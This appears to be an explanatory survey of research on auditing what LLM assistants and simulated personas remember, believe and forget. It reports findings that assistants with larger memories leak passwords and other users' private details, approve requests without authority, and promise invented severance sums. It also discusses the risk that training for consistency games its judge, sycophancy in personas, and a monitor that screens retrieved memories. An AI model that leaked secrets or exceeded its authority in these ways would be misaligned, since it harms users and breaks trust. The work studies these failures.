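The team tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each. Violations included revealing one patient's details to another and approving requests without authority. The table covers the five designs whose trends the team describes. Its middle columns rate each design from 0 to 1 on how strongly its searches favour recent records and on how many of the retrieved items are summaries.

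| Design | Preference for recent records | Summaries among retrieved items | Violations as memory grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent items only | 1.0 | 0.0 | Roughly flat |
| Search by meaning | 0.0 | 0.0 | Clear rise |
| Smallville's design | 0.5 | 0.15 | Clear rise |
| MemTree, a tree of summaries | 0.1 | 0.45 | Clear rise |
| Self-Controlled Memory, originals with summaries | 0.4 | 0.8 | Clear rise |

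In the invented workplaces, the designs whose violation rates clearly rose reached about 30% to 50%, while the design limited to recent items often stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers chose test emails that had already caused at least one design to fail, so these figures don't estimate everyday risk. On randomly chosen emails, the rates were lower but still rose.

As the store grows, wide searches reach further back and are more likely to find a record that belongs to another person or situation. Summaries can add a claim that no original record contains. In one example, two emails gave severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The summary turned these figures into a range for European staff, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000.

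The evidence against summaries is weaker than the evidence against wide searches. Al-Tawaha and colleagues name Smallville's design among those that often retrieve summaries, but they rate it at only 0.15 in their appendix. Searching by meaning also led to a clear rise, even though it retrieved no summaries.

The judging model also overestimated the rates. In a sample checked by hand, a human annotator agreed with the model on 81 of the 161 replies it had attributed to memory. The researchers argue that such false alarms don't depend on how much an assistant remembers, so they can't explain the rise. But the model wrongly called 35 replies unsafe when the assistant had no memory, and 112 when it had one. If having a memory leads to more false alarms, having a larger one might too.

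A second experiment used agents that operate a person's computer and keep their memories in plain text files. Each agent had a note from its own earlier work, and following that note again would expose a password or similar secret. The researchers planted unique strings as the secrets, so a program could detect any leak without the judge. They then added up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes about other work.

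Leaks increased with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 leaked in two of 20 tests on one platform and six of 20 on another. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text drew attention away from safety instructions and made handling secrets seem routine, but the experiment didn't separate these explanations.

A monitor built to reduce the risk inspects retrieved memories before the model answers. It can remove a suspicious record, have the model answer without memory, or send the case for review. It caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office, but about half of its alarms were false.

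In another test, the researchers shuffled the interactions before loading them, and the upward trend largely remained. The content of an assistant's memory therefore mattered more than the order in which it was stored. That makes sense for leaks of private information, but it would be a defect in a persona's relationships. Marcus should feel differently about Dana depending on whether an apology came before or after a quarrel.

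It is hard to tell whether a persona has changed because of its experiences or because its memory store has grown. A researcher could ask Isabella about literature using three versions of her store: one from before the party planning, one that includes the planning conversations, and one that replaces those conversations with the same amount of unrelated text. If only the second version made her keen on literature, the other characters' suggestions would explain the change. If the third did too, the extra text alone would be enough to cause it.

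## How can an auditor tell what a persona remembers?

When an auditor asks a persona what it remembers, the answer may not match what is in the store or what reached the prompt. Suppose a researcher asks Marcus whether Dana's job interview was at the hospital. If he says yes, he may have a record of the conversation, or he may just be agreeing with the question. If he says he doesn't know, the record may still be in his store but ranked too low for the search to return it.

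Asking the model the same question without the persona's memories helps an auditor detect guesses. If the model still gives the same right answer, that answer isn't evidence that the persona remembers the event. Yuan and colleagues collected answers with and without retrieved memories and compared both with the correct answer. With raw conversation records and the best search method, memory improved the answers to 79% of questions. With a keyword search of the same records, it improved 57% and left 25% unchanged.

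A persona can answer wrongly even when its memory store contains the information it needs. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a character named Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether Amara would write one from a distant resort, the model answered "maybe". The store held enough detail to answer "no", but the search had returned a vaguer note about "certain visits to places".

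If a persona's memory is in the model's weights, an auditor has no record to check, and the model may invent an answer when it forgets. *Route to Remember* (2026) tested a model with this kind of memory. The model answered 60% of questions about the newest facts correctly, but only 33% of those about the oldest. From the newest facts to the oldest, invented answers rose from 33% to 52%, and omissions rose from 7% to 16%. An auditor who counted only omissions would miss most of the forgetting.

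Even a correct answer doesn't show that the persona will use what it knows. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) examined 722 cases in which an assistant using the Mem0 memory system correctly stated a fact about the user but failed to act on it. Such an assistant might know about a user's pollen allergy and still suggest a spring picnic in an open field.

### Checking claims against the store

In Smallville, Park and colleagues checked residents' claims about two pieces of news against their memory streams. At the start, only Isabella knew about her party and only Sam knew about his candidacy for mayor. After two simulated days, the team asked all 25 residents whether they knew about the party and who was running for mayor. Thirteen knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy, and each of these claims matched a dialogue in the resident's memory stream.

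"Generative Agents" does not report checking the memory stores of the residents who said they hadn't heard the news, 12 about the party and 17 about the election. In another set of interviews, Rajiv gave a vague answer about the election, although he had heard that Sam was running. The counts therefore show how many residents could report the news, and more may have had it in their stores. To check a "no", an auditor has to search the resident's store for any record of the news.

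The wording of the questions matters too. The question about the party mentions the party, so a bare "yes" is weak evidence. Klaus's answer was more informative because he added that Isabella had invited him to Hobbs Cafe on 14 February. The question about the mayor gives away less of the answer, because a resident has to supply the candidate's name.

Checking a reflection takes more work, because it may cite only some of the evidence behind it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) compares a memory first with the records it cites, and then with the wider history, using only events from before it was written. If the cited records don't fully support the memory but the wider history does, the memory is valid and only its citations are incomplete. Other memories drawn from the same history don't count as independent evidence, since a mistaken reflection could otherwise appear to confirm itself.

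### Reconstructing a person from the store

*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant's memory without relying on its answers, by measuring how much another model can learn about a user from what the assistant has stored.

1. They create 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts: seven skills, seven areas of knowledge, seven past episodes, five self-descriptions and five preferences about how an assistant should help.
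2. For each fact, a model writes an everyday request that could bring it up without naming it. For a man who knows his local roads, the request is for help putting several stops in order. A separate model call sees only the request and rejects it if it gives the fact away.
3. A model plays the user and works through the 31 requests with an assistant, in conversations of up to 25 turns. The assistant's memory builds up from one request to the next. Only the memory system differs between the assistants.
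4. After the last request, a reader model fills in a short description for each fact, such as the user's geographic knowledge, or writes "unknown". It does this once from the whole store and once from the five items that the system's own search returns.
5. A judge model compares each description with the hidden fact and gives it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

The recovery score is the average of the five category averages:

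B = (1/5) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_i s_i

Here n_c is the number of facts in category c, and s_i is the score for fact i in that category. The categories therefore count equally, although some have seven facts and others five.

The researchers compared four memory systems with an assistant that had no memory. One system keeps a word-for-word transcript, A-MEM writes linked notes, Mem0 extracts facts, and Mem-T uses a specially trained model to decide what to store and how to search.

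| System | Requests completed | Recovery from the full store | Recovery from the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.94% | 0 | – |
| Transcript | 99.94% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-MEM | 99.94% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | 99.87% | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | 99.94% | 0.130 (not comparable) | 0.465 |

Success at the requests doesn't measure memory here, because an assistant could complete almost all of them without remembering anything. The best format also depends on which of the two ways the store is read. The transcript contains the most information, but A-MEM's notes are easier to find with a search.

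Mem-T's full-store score is low because most users' stores were too long for the reader model, which then answered "unknown". A typical store contained about 470,000 characters. When the same reader received only five items, the score rose to 0.465, so the stores did contain the information. An auditor would have to read a store of this size in parts.

Episodes were much harder to recover than preferences. For the three comparable systems, episodes scored 0.42 to 0.45 from the full store and 0.24 to 0.35 from the top five. Preferences scored 0.76 to 0.77 from the full store and 0.72 to 0.74 from the top five. Users often state how they want to be helped, but an episode may come up only once. The hidden fact about an episode also usually includes what the event meant to the user.

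One user, a schoolgirl, had realized during a journal assignment that asking questions helps more than pretending to understand. In the conversation meant to reveal this, she asked for help with a worksheet and liked the suggested thought "I don't have to know it yet." The reader recovered study techniques from the stores, but not the realization. Ma and colleagues conclude that the systems had recorded the event without its meaning. But the lines they quote don't mention the assignment, so a reader would have little to work from even with a perfect record of them. A persona's own store records events as they happen instead of hints about them, so its episodes may be easier to recover.

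The researchers also tested whether the retrieved items help a model play the user. They collected 10,000 answers to PersonaGym questions, 2,500 in each of four conditions. The answers averaged 4.10 to 4.13 out of 5 when the model had the top five items from one of the three comparable systems, and 3.88 when it had no memory.

### What caused each failure?

Ma and colleagues count a fact as recovered if it scores at least 0.75. For every other fact, a model works through up to three questions:

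- Could the request have led the user to reveal the fact? If not, the cause is the request.
- Did the conversation reveal enough to infer the fact? If so, the cause is a memory failure.
- If it did not, did the assistant come near the topic? If the assistant did, the simulated user said too little. Otherwise the assistant is at fault.

The table shows the results for all 1,550 facts.

| System and reading | Recovered | Memory failure | Unsuitable request | Assistant missed the topic | User said too little |
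|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, full store | 982 | 481 | 43 | 41 | 3 |
| Transcript, top five | 682 | 666 | 56 | 107 | 39 |
| A-MEM, full store | 950 | 500 | 45 | 51 | 4 |
| A-MEM, top five | 769 | 578 | 49 | 114 | 40 |
| Mem0, full store | 961 | 494 | 44 | 46 | 5 |
| Mem0, top five | 628 | 687 | 55 | 132 | 48 |

"Memory failure" can mean that the system never stored a fact or that its search missed it. To tell which, an auditor has to compare the reader's answers from the full store with its answers from the standard search. For the man who knows his local roads, the full store in the three comparable systems contained notes about routes around his town, and the reader described his knowledge well enough to score 0.75. The standard search used a query about what best described the user's "geographic_knowledge". In A-MEM, the top results were remarks about the wording of messages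 to customers, and the reader answered "unknown" even though the routes were in the store. A more concrete question about roads might have found them, so a top-five score also depends on how the auditor phrases the query.

A low score from the full store doesn't prove that the system failed to record something. The transcript system saved every turn, yet 481 of its facts count as memory failures. The reader may have failed to draw the right inference, the judge may have been too strict, or the conversation may have revealed less than the model estimated. A-MEM and Mem0 scored within 0.013 of the transcript system, so rewriting the conversations seems to have lost little that this reader could use.

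The cause labels also understate search failures. With the transcript system, 300 fewer facts were recovered from the top five than from the full store, but memory failures rose by only 185. The other 115 were assigned to other causes, although the conversations were the same. This can happen because the model that looks for disclosure reads only the conversation designed for each fact. If the full-store reader found the fact in another conversation and the search missed it, the procedure may attribute the failure to the assistant or the user. Ma and colleagues warn against reading these increases as changes in how the assistant or user behaved. Counting the facts recovered from the full store but not from the top five would measure search failures more directly.

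Human reviewers agreed with 90 of 120 cause labels (75%). They agreed in 71 of 86 cases (82.6%) on whether the conversation had revealed the fact. GPT-5.4-mini attributed 83% of the failures to memory and 9% to the assistant missing the topic, while GPT-5.5 attributed 69% and 25%. The exact division between causes is therefore uncertain, but replacing the judge that scored recovery did not change which system came first in either reading.

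### Auditing a persona's memory of its own life

All the users in this test are simulated and based in the United States. The researchers also chose facts on which each user had a clear position, so they regard the scores as upper bounds. The larger difference for personas is that the test measures what an assistant remembers about someone else. An audit of a persona's memory of its own life would need several changes:

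| Part of the audit | Assistant remembering a user | Persona remembering its own life |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as true | A hidden list of facts | The simulation's event log |
| Whether it could know | Whether the user revealed the fact | Whether the persona perceived the event or heard about it |
| How to search | A standard question about a trait | Questions someone in the story might ask, on a given simulated date |
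| Wrong answers | "Unknown" and false statements both score 0 | Separate counts for admitted gaps and false memories |
| Standard | Recovery of every fact | The limit that the designer specified |

The event log has to record who perceived each event, or the auditor can't distinguish forgetting from never having known. The auditor's questions should go through the persona's own search, with its usual weights for recency and importance. The auditor should put them to a copy of the persona, because in designs like Smallville's every search updates the last-access time of the records it returns, which makes them easier to recall later.

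A separate model, outside the story, should also read the items that the persona receives. If it finds a record of the party among them and Marcus still denies knowing about it, the search worked correctly. The model playing Marcus may have overlooked the record, or Marcus may have a reason to keep quiet. An auditor can judge whether he has such a reason only by knowing his goals.

Many memory systems may not keep the information an audit requires. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects, and found that research concentrates more on collecting and retrieving information than on governing it. A designer who wants a later audit has to start logging before the simulation runs.

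### Changing one stage at a time

A record may be missing from the prompt without its absence having caused the answer. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) test for the cause by correcting the output of one stage (writing, updating, retrieving or answering) and checking whether the answer becomes right. They studied 467 failures of an assistant that ran on a small model and remembered both text and images. Of the 394 failures they traced to a stage, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating and 38% in answering. The other 73 had no identifiable source.

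Answering accounted for a larger share of failures here than in the text-only tests by Yuan and colleagues. The small model and the need to interpret images may explain some of the difference.

Errors in updating are easy to miss because the new record looks normal. In one case from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a small model replaced a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. An auditor reading the store would find a plausible sentence about hiking, and would need an earlier version of the record to discover the loss.

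Jiang and colleagues also planted errors in memories that had previously led to correct answers, and 267 answers became wrong. When they restored the original fact, 209 of these became right again and three stayed wrong. The other 55, about a fifth of the total, had nothing to do with the planted errors, because they were chance changes or also appeared after an edit that only reordered sentences. An auditor should therefore repeat the unchanged call several times before concluding that a correction made the difference.

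MemDoctor can also diagnose an assistant's failures without the correct answer, by working backwards from the reply. It checks for the necessary fact in the retrieved records, then in lower-ranked records, and then in earlier versions. If none of them contains the fact correctly, it attributes the failure to the step that wrote the records to memory. It accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in memory.

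A record that is easy to find can still be false. In one example, the assistant stored a picture of a wallflower under the label "frangipani" and later cited that record as proof. An auditor of a simulation can catch false records by comparing each record with the event log.

### When forgetting is part of the design

When a persona's memories are meant to decay or be deleted, an answer of "I don't know" doesn't prove that they are gone. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested deletion with 456 invented secrets in long conversations. Each secret appears in an explicit statement and can also be inferred by combining other messages. After deleting the explicit statement, the researchers asked about the secret in two ways. In one, the system searched its memory as usual. In the other, the model received all the surviving records related to the secret.

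With a search over individual messages, deleting the statement reduced correct answers from 91–95% to 57–60%. When the models received the surviving records directly, they still answered 96–99% correctly. Zhang and colleagues calculate the hidden share of what remains recoverable as

hidden share = (recovery from surviving records − recovery through search) / recovery from surviving records

One system that retrieves whole conversations recovered 24.3% of the secrets through search and 98.7% from the surviving records, so its hidden share was about 75%. Guessing can't explain these results, because one of the models, when tested, recovered none of the secrets from the questions alone or from the most revealing single message. Each question had four options that differed in one detail, and an answer counted only if the model also got it right with the options in a different order.

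Whether the clues left behind by a deleted memory matter depends on why it was deleted. Suppose the software deletes Marcus's record of Dana's interview, but he still remembers that she bought a suit, asked about parking at the hospital and took Friday off. If the deletion is meant to simulate ordinary forgetting, Marcus may reasonably work out that she had an interview, as a human neighbour could. If Dana were a real participant who had withdrawn from a study, the remaining clues would be a privacy problem.

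An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a persona with forgetting something it never stored. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* by using two versions of each conversation. In one, the user asks the assistant to forget a fact, and in the other, a short exchange of small talk replaces the request. An assistant gets credit for forgetting only if it remembers the fact in the small-talk version. Further questions check whether unrelated memories survived. No system tested fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the 135 requests.

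The same comparison works for decay. A researcher can make two copies of Marcus's store, turn decay off in one, and ask Marcus the same questions with each. If he recalls an event only with decay off, decay explains the loss. Both copies should come from the same moment in one run, because two complete runs would give Marcus different experiences.

The auditor should also check that the persona forgets in the way the designer chose. A record that decay has only moved down the ranking should still be in the full store, but a deleted record should be missing from both readings.

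### Why does Marcus deny knowing about the party?

On Monday 2 March, Dana tells her neighbour Marcus that she is having a party on Saturday the 14th. On Thursday the 12th, another neighbour asks him whether he has heard about a party that weekend, and he says he hasn't. The auditor starts from a saved copy of Marcus's state from just before the question.

1. **Event log.** The log contains Dana's words and shows that Marcus was close enough to hear them. If he had been indoors and nobody else had told him, his denial would be correct.
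2. **Store.** The auditor looks for records from that time and speaker, because the record may not contain the word "party". It reads "Dana is having people over on the 14th", which agrees with the log.
3. **Retrieved items.** The search log shows that this record ranked seventh, while only five records reached the prompt. Marcus's design uses Smallville's rate of decay without rescaling, so after 240 hours the record's recency is 0.995²⁴⁰, or 0.30. With importance at 0.20 and relevance at 0.85, its total is 1.35, compared with 1.50 for the fifth record. When the auditor turns decay off for every record, it ranks second. Decay therefore kept it out of the prompt.
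4. **Answer.** The auditor runs the original call 20 times, and Marcus never mentions the party. The auditor then replaces the fifth item with the missing record and runs the call another 20 times. Marcus mentions the party in 18 of them, so the missing record explains his denial.

Other findings would have led to other diagnoses:

| Did Marcus hear the news? | Is it in his store? | Was it in the prompt? | Explanation of the denial |
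|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | He never knew |
| Yes | No | No | The software failed to save the news or later removed it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The search left it out |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model overlooked it, or Marcus withheld it |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | The denial is right, but the store contains a false or leaked record |

To tell whether anything is wrong, the auditor has to compare the result with the limit the designer specified, because a real neighbour might also forget an invitation after ten days. Suppose the specification gives Marcus a 30% chance of recalling an ordinary invitation after ten days. A single denial is then the most likely outcome, so it is weak evidence of whether the software works.

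The auditor can test the limit with 40 comparable events. At a 30% recall rate, Marcus should recall about 12, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 2.9, if he forgets each event independently. Recalling 11 would fit the specification, and recalling only one would suggest that he forgets too much. Recalling 30 would also be a fault, although a test that rewarded complete recall would score it highest of the three. If the designer had instead specified that residents remember every invitation until the event has passed, Marcus's one denial would show a fault.

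## How can a persona's goals and beliefs be recorded?

If the news of Dana's party was in Marcus's prompt and he still denied knowing about it, an auditor needs some record of what he wants and believes to tell an oversight from a deliberate silence. Researchers use the term latent state for three different things that such a record could describe:

- a variable that the software stores and puts in the prompt, such as "Marcus believes that Dana is annoyed with him";
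- a state that someone infers from the persona's answers or behaviour;
- a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes.

The three can disagree. Marcus's store may contain the belief that Dana is annoyed, while a copy of him says in an interview that he and Dana get on well. Perhaps the belief never reached the prompt, or Marcus is being polite.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
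|---|---|---|
| Stored variable | What the software held at a given moment and, with a log of prompts, whether the model received it | Whether the model used it |
| Inferred state | How the persona answers a question at a given moment, including about beliefs that nobody wrote down | Whether the belief was there before the question, or whether the answer is candid |
| Activation pattern | Whether the model's activations resemble those it produces when it displays a known trait | What the persona believes about a particular person or event, unless someone has built and tested a reading for it |

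### A belief as an entry in the store

In the earlier example of a misunderstanding, Marcus greeted Dana on Tuesday while she was wearing earphones, and he took her silence for annoyance. After another awkward meeting on Wednesday, his store might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Belief | Dana is annoyed with me |
| Strength, from 0 to 1 | 0.7 |
| Time | Wednesday, 18:30 |
| Supporting memories | 431 (Tuesday: she walked past without answering) and 438 (Wednesday: she nodded and didn't stop) |
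| Previous value | 0.4, Tuesday, 19:00 |
| Reason for change | "She didn't stop to talk today either" |
| Written by | The model and prompt that produced the update |

A reader needs the previous strength of a belief as well as the latest to tell whether Marcus has suspected Dana for months or only since yesterday. The supporting memories let the reader judge how good the evidence is. The number is most useful for following one belief over time, with the same model and prompt, because a model that writes 0.7 isn't necessarily right seven times in ten, and another model might write 0.5 on the same evidence.

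A goal is active, achieved or abandoned rather than true or false, so it needs a slightly different entry from a belief. Ding and colleagues describe stored items by six properties. One of these, actionability, separates evidence from preferences, policies, skills and commitments. "Dana is annoyed with me" is a belief Marcus might reason from, while "avoid Dana until she apologizes" is a policy. If the software stores both in one sentence, nobody can later change the belief without also changing the policy. Another property, recoverability, is whether the software can undo what followed from an item. If Marcus learns about the earphones, the software should be able to find the plan he based on his mistake.

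*AGENTGROUPCHAT* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early system with beliefs of this kind, simulates debates within a group. Each character has a fixed description and a set of beliefs with scores. People write the initial beliefs, and the model raises or lowers the scores after each round, within a limit. What the system calls a belief can be a goal. In a story based on the television series *Succession*, where Logan Roy's children compete to take over his company, Kendall Roy begins by trying to persuade his father to let him inherit, but could gradually come to prefer starting a company of his own.

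The limit stops a character from dropping an aim because of one remark, but it also makes the record lag behind events. If Marcus's entry could change by only 0.1 per round, it would take five rounds to fall from 0.7 to 0.2 after Dana explained about the earphones. During that time, his prompt would contain both her explanation and a belief that contradicts it.

Gu and colleagues tested whether another stored variable, each character's regard for the others, responds to events. They instructed the other characters to like one character less and checked whether that character's average regard for them fell in each round. It fell in all 25 rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, in 21 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in 16 with Tencent's HunYuan-ChatStd. Some models also did not always write belief updates in the required form. GPT-4 Turbo always did, but HunYuan-ChatStd did so only 76% of the time, which would leave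 gaps in a log.

None of this shows that the scores affect what characters do. The researchers removed planning, thinking, reflection and memory in turn and measured how varied the dialogue became, but they didn't try removing beliefs.

### Logging the steps before an action

A belief entry records one variable, but a model may generate several intermediate texts before a persona acts. *Concordia*, a Google DeepMind library for building social simulations, keeps these texts separate. It builds each character from components for functions such as memory and chains of thought. Its example characters answer three questions before they act: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. A "game master", also built from components, then determines the outcome.

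*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes how the software combines the outputs of a character's context components, and how a single acting component turns the result into an action. A log of all the outputs could show that Marcus's situation component produced "Dana is ignoring me" just before he asked someone else for a favour, which would narrow down where the idea entered. But the sentence is still text that a model wrote, and it may have had little effect on the action.

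According to Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), every component of the library since version 2.0 (July 2025) has had to provide functions for saving and restoring its state, and a simulation can save a checkpoint after each turn. Version 2.3 added structured logs, which users have to switch on. The current version, 2.4 (March 2026), lets users pause a simulation and edit its state on screen.

The release notes describe two corrections that affect the reliability of such records. Before version 2.2, if a character had to answer with a number and the model's reply wasn't one, the standard acting component returned 0.0. A researcher tracking the strength of a belief could therefore have seen it drop to zero when the model had answered in words. The software now returns "nan", for "not a number". Version 2.4 added variables that had been missing from the save and restore functions, so a character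 restored from an older checkpoint may have differed from the one the researcher saved.

### Putting the question to a copy

Most of what a persona believes never gets an entry, because no designer can list every belief in advance. A researcher can ask instead, but an interview is also an event. If Marcus hears the question "Is Dana annoyed with you?" on Tuesday, the software may store it, and by Wednesday he may be worrying about something that he would otherwise never have considered. The remedy is to question a copy:

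1. Pause the simulation and save a snapshot of Marcus's complete state.
2. Load the snapshot into a copy that has no connection to the town.
3. Ask the copy one question and save its answer, along with the memories that the software retrieved for it.
4. Discard the copy, and use a fresh one for the next question, so that earlier questions can't influence later answers.
5. Let the original continue from the point where it stopped.

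A researcher can repeat this every simulated evening with the same wording to track changes. Marcus might rate Dana's annoyance at 1 on Monday, 4 on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday, on a scale from 1 to 7. Several copies of Marcus should answer each time, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If Tuesday's answers range from 2 to 6, the rise from 4 to 5 is weak evidence that his belief changed.

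Questioning a copy keeps the question from affecting the simulation, but the wording can still affect the answer. It suggests that Dana might be annoyed, and a cooperative model may go along with that. Asking Marcus about Priya, a neighbour with whom nothing has happened, gives a baseline. If he also rates her annoyance at 4, his rating for Dana reflects the question more than it reflects Dana. The order of the options can also affect the answer, so a researcher has to keep it fixed or vary it deliberately. Concordia has included a "parallel stateless questionnaire" since version 2.1, and its questionnaire simulation can load saved memories.

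Secrets are harder to learn by interviewing copies of a persona. If Marcus is hiding his own application for the hospital job, a copy that plays him well will hide it from an interviewer too. The prompt could tell the copy that it is thinking privately, but this makes the interview less like any situation in the story. If the secret is stored as a variable, the researcher can read it directly and compare it with the copies' answers to see how candid they are.

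Someone can also infer a state without asking the persona anything, by having another model read what the persona has said and done. The memory system QUMem does this for assistants. Wang and colleagues write the inferred state of a user as

Z = Φ(H, q)

where H is the history and q is the current request. One call to a model determines what information the request needs, another plans the searches, and a third infers the state from the results. Since q is part of the formula, the same history can produce different states for different requests. That suits an assistant that needs only the preferences relevant to the task. For a record of how a persona's beliefs change, however, the question has to stay the same, or a change in the question will look like a change in the persona.

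### Consistent with what?

Several answers or remarks together allow a further check, which is whether they fit one another and the persona's description. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, split this into three measures. A judge model, J, compares two texts and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they are not. For a persona with a description P that speaks T lines, r₁ to r_T, the measures are:

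prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T and every earlier line i

Q&A = (1/(T K)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description. Line-to-line consistency is the share of later lines that contradict none of the earlier ones. Q&A consistency uses K questions about the persona, such as whether she is comfortable in crowds. The correct answer, aₖ, comes from the description, and âₜₖ is the answer a model infers from the conversation up to line t. Nobody asks the persona these questions, so they can't influence what she says next.

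The first two measures can give opposite results. For example, a simulated patient's description might say that she avoids crowds, while she speaks four lines about parties.

| What the patient says | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line |
|---|---|---|
| Four times that she loves big parties | 0 | 1 |
| Once that she loves them, then three times that crowds frighten her | 0.75 | 0 |

The patient in the top row is a different person from the one the designer asked for, but she never contradicts herself. The patient in the bottom row makes a mistake in her first line and then returns to her description, so every later line counts against her because it conflicts with the first line.

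Abdulhai and colleagues generated conversations of 10 to 60 turns with three small models. The personas were students with one of 27 learning styles, patients with one of 100 mental health conditions, and people making conversation.

| Persona | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama 8B | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Student | Gemma 2B | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
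| Student | Mistral 7B | 0.728 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Patient | Llama 8B | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| Patient | Gemma 2B | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Patient | Mistral 7B | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
| Conversation partner | Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| Conversation partner | Gemma 2B | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| Conversation partner | Mistral 7B | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |

On average, 91% of lines agreed with the earlier ones, but only 74% fitted the character's description. The gap is widest for Llama's conversation partners and Gemma's students. Someone who read only the transcript would probably find those characters convincing, because they wouldn't have seen the description. Llama's patients, at 68.1%, are an exception to Abdulhai and colleagues' claim that line-to-line consistency is uniformly high. Simulated patients tend to be "cured" after a few kind words from the therapist, which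 may account for some of the contradictions.

Judgments of consistency are also partly subjective. The paper reports two different figures for agreement among its human raters, 0.06 in the text and 0.30 in the tables, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In both sets of figures, the judge model agreed with people more than they agreed with one another. The judge model did worst on Q&A consistency in open-ended conversation, where it matched the human verdict on effectively a yes-or-no question only 49.6% of the time.

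The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning. The model held whole conversations, the judge scored each line against the description, and training made high-scoring lines more likely. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% for conversation partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These gains were larger than those from two other training methods. If they are measured from the scores in the table above, the final scores were about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90.

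The model was trained to raise the same measure that shows these gains, so it could have learned to get higher scores from the judge without playing personas better, for instance by restating its description in every line. This is less likely because people who read ten of the new conversations also found an improvement. However, the test conversations used existing personas, so they provide little evidence of how the trained model would play a new one.

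Training for consistency can also remove changes that should happen. A patient who responds to several weeks of therapy, or a Marcus who stops resenting Dana once he learns about the earphones, loses points for contradicting earlier lines. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as static and may penalize justified changes of mind. If belief entries recorded a reason for each change, a judge with access to them could avoid penalizing contradictions that the story explains.

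### Reading the model's activations

A persona's answers and stored entries are both text. The model's activations provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the persona says, but only someone with access to the model's weights can read them, and they can't be interpreted until someone has linked them to behaviour.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does this for character traits. For a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, an automated procedure writes some instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The model answers the same questions under both. The vector for the trait is the difference between the average activations:

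v = mean activation when the trait appears − mean activation when it doesn't

For a new prompt with activation a, the reading is then (a · v) / |v|. This is how far the activation extends in the direction of the trait.

The researchers tested this on two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts as the traits. Adding v to the activations made the models show more of the trait, so the direction affects behaviour and isn't only correlated with it. The researchers also took readings at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. These correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the reply showed the trait, as scored by another model. Much of that correlation came from the difference between prompts that plainly encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. It was weaker among prompts of the same kind, so the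 readings are better for detecting an obvious shift than a slow drift.

Measuring the model's sycophancy before each of Isabella's replies could help investigate whether she adopted other Smallville residents' interests because the model was too agreeable. The measurement would not show whether she had come to believe that she liked English literature, because sycophancy is a general tendency rather than a belief about a particular thing.

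Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a character in a short story held a true or a false belief. Altering those activations changed the model's answers about what characters believed. Researchers know what each character in such stories has seen, so they can check every classifier output. For a persona with months of memories, they would need to check the outputs against events in the simulation's log.

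*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles. The models' activations differed mainly by how closely the role resembled the ordinary helpful assistant. In conversations about emotional distress or the model's own nature, models tended to drift away from the assistant's end of this scale. The paper treats this drift as a safety problem, but in a simulation the concern is movement towards the assistant. If the readings for Marcus move that way, the model may be slipping out of character.

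The model's activations also aren't specific to one character. When the model writes Marcus's reply, the same activations represent Dana's words, the narrator's description and Marcus's memories. A high reading for anger could therefore come from Dana's anger rather than Marcus's.

### Edit one belief and run the scene again

Each of these records can be accurate while having no effect on what the persona does. The direct test is to change the belief, keep everything else the same, and see whether the persona acts differently. On Thursday morning Marcus is expecting a parcel and needs someone to take it in. Dana usually does this for him. The auditor loads the snapshot from just before he chooses, lowers the strength of "Dana is annoyed with me" from 0.7 to 0.1, and lets the scene run. The effect is

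effect = share of runs in which he asks someone else, with the original belief − the same share, with the edited belief

Both versions have to run many times because Marcus may choose differently from the same starting point. The number of runs needed depends on how much his choices vary.

Suppose the auditor runs each version 20 times. The table shows invented counts of the runs in which Marcus asks someone else, for two cases. In one, the idea appears only in the belief entry in his prompt. In the other, a reflection also includes the sentence "Dana has been avoiding me lately".

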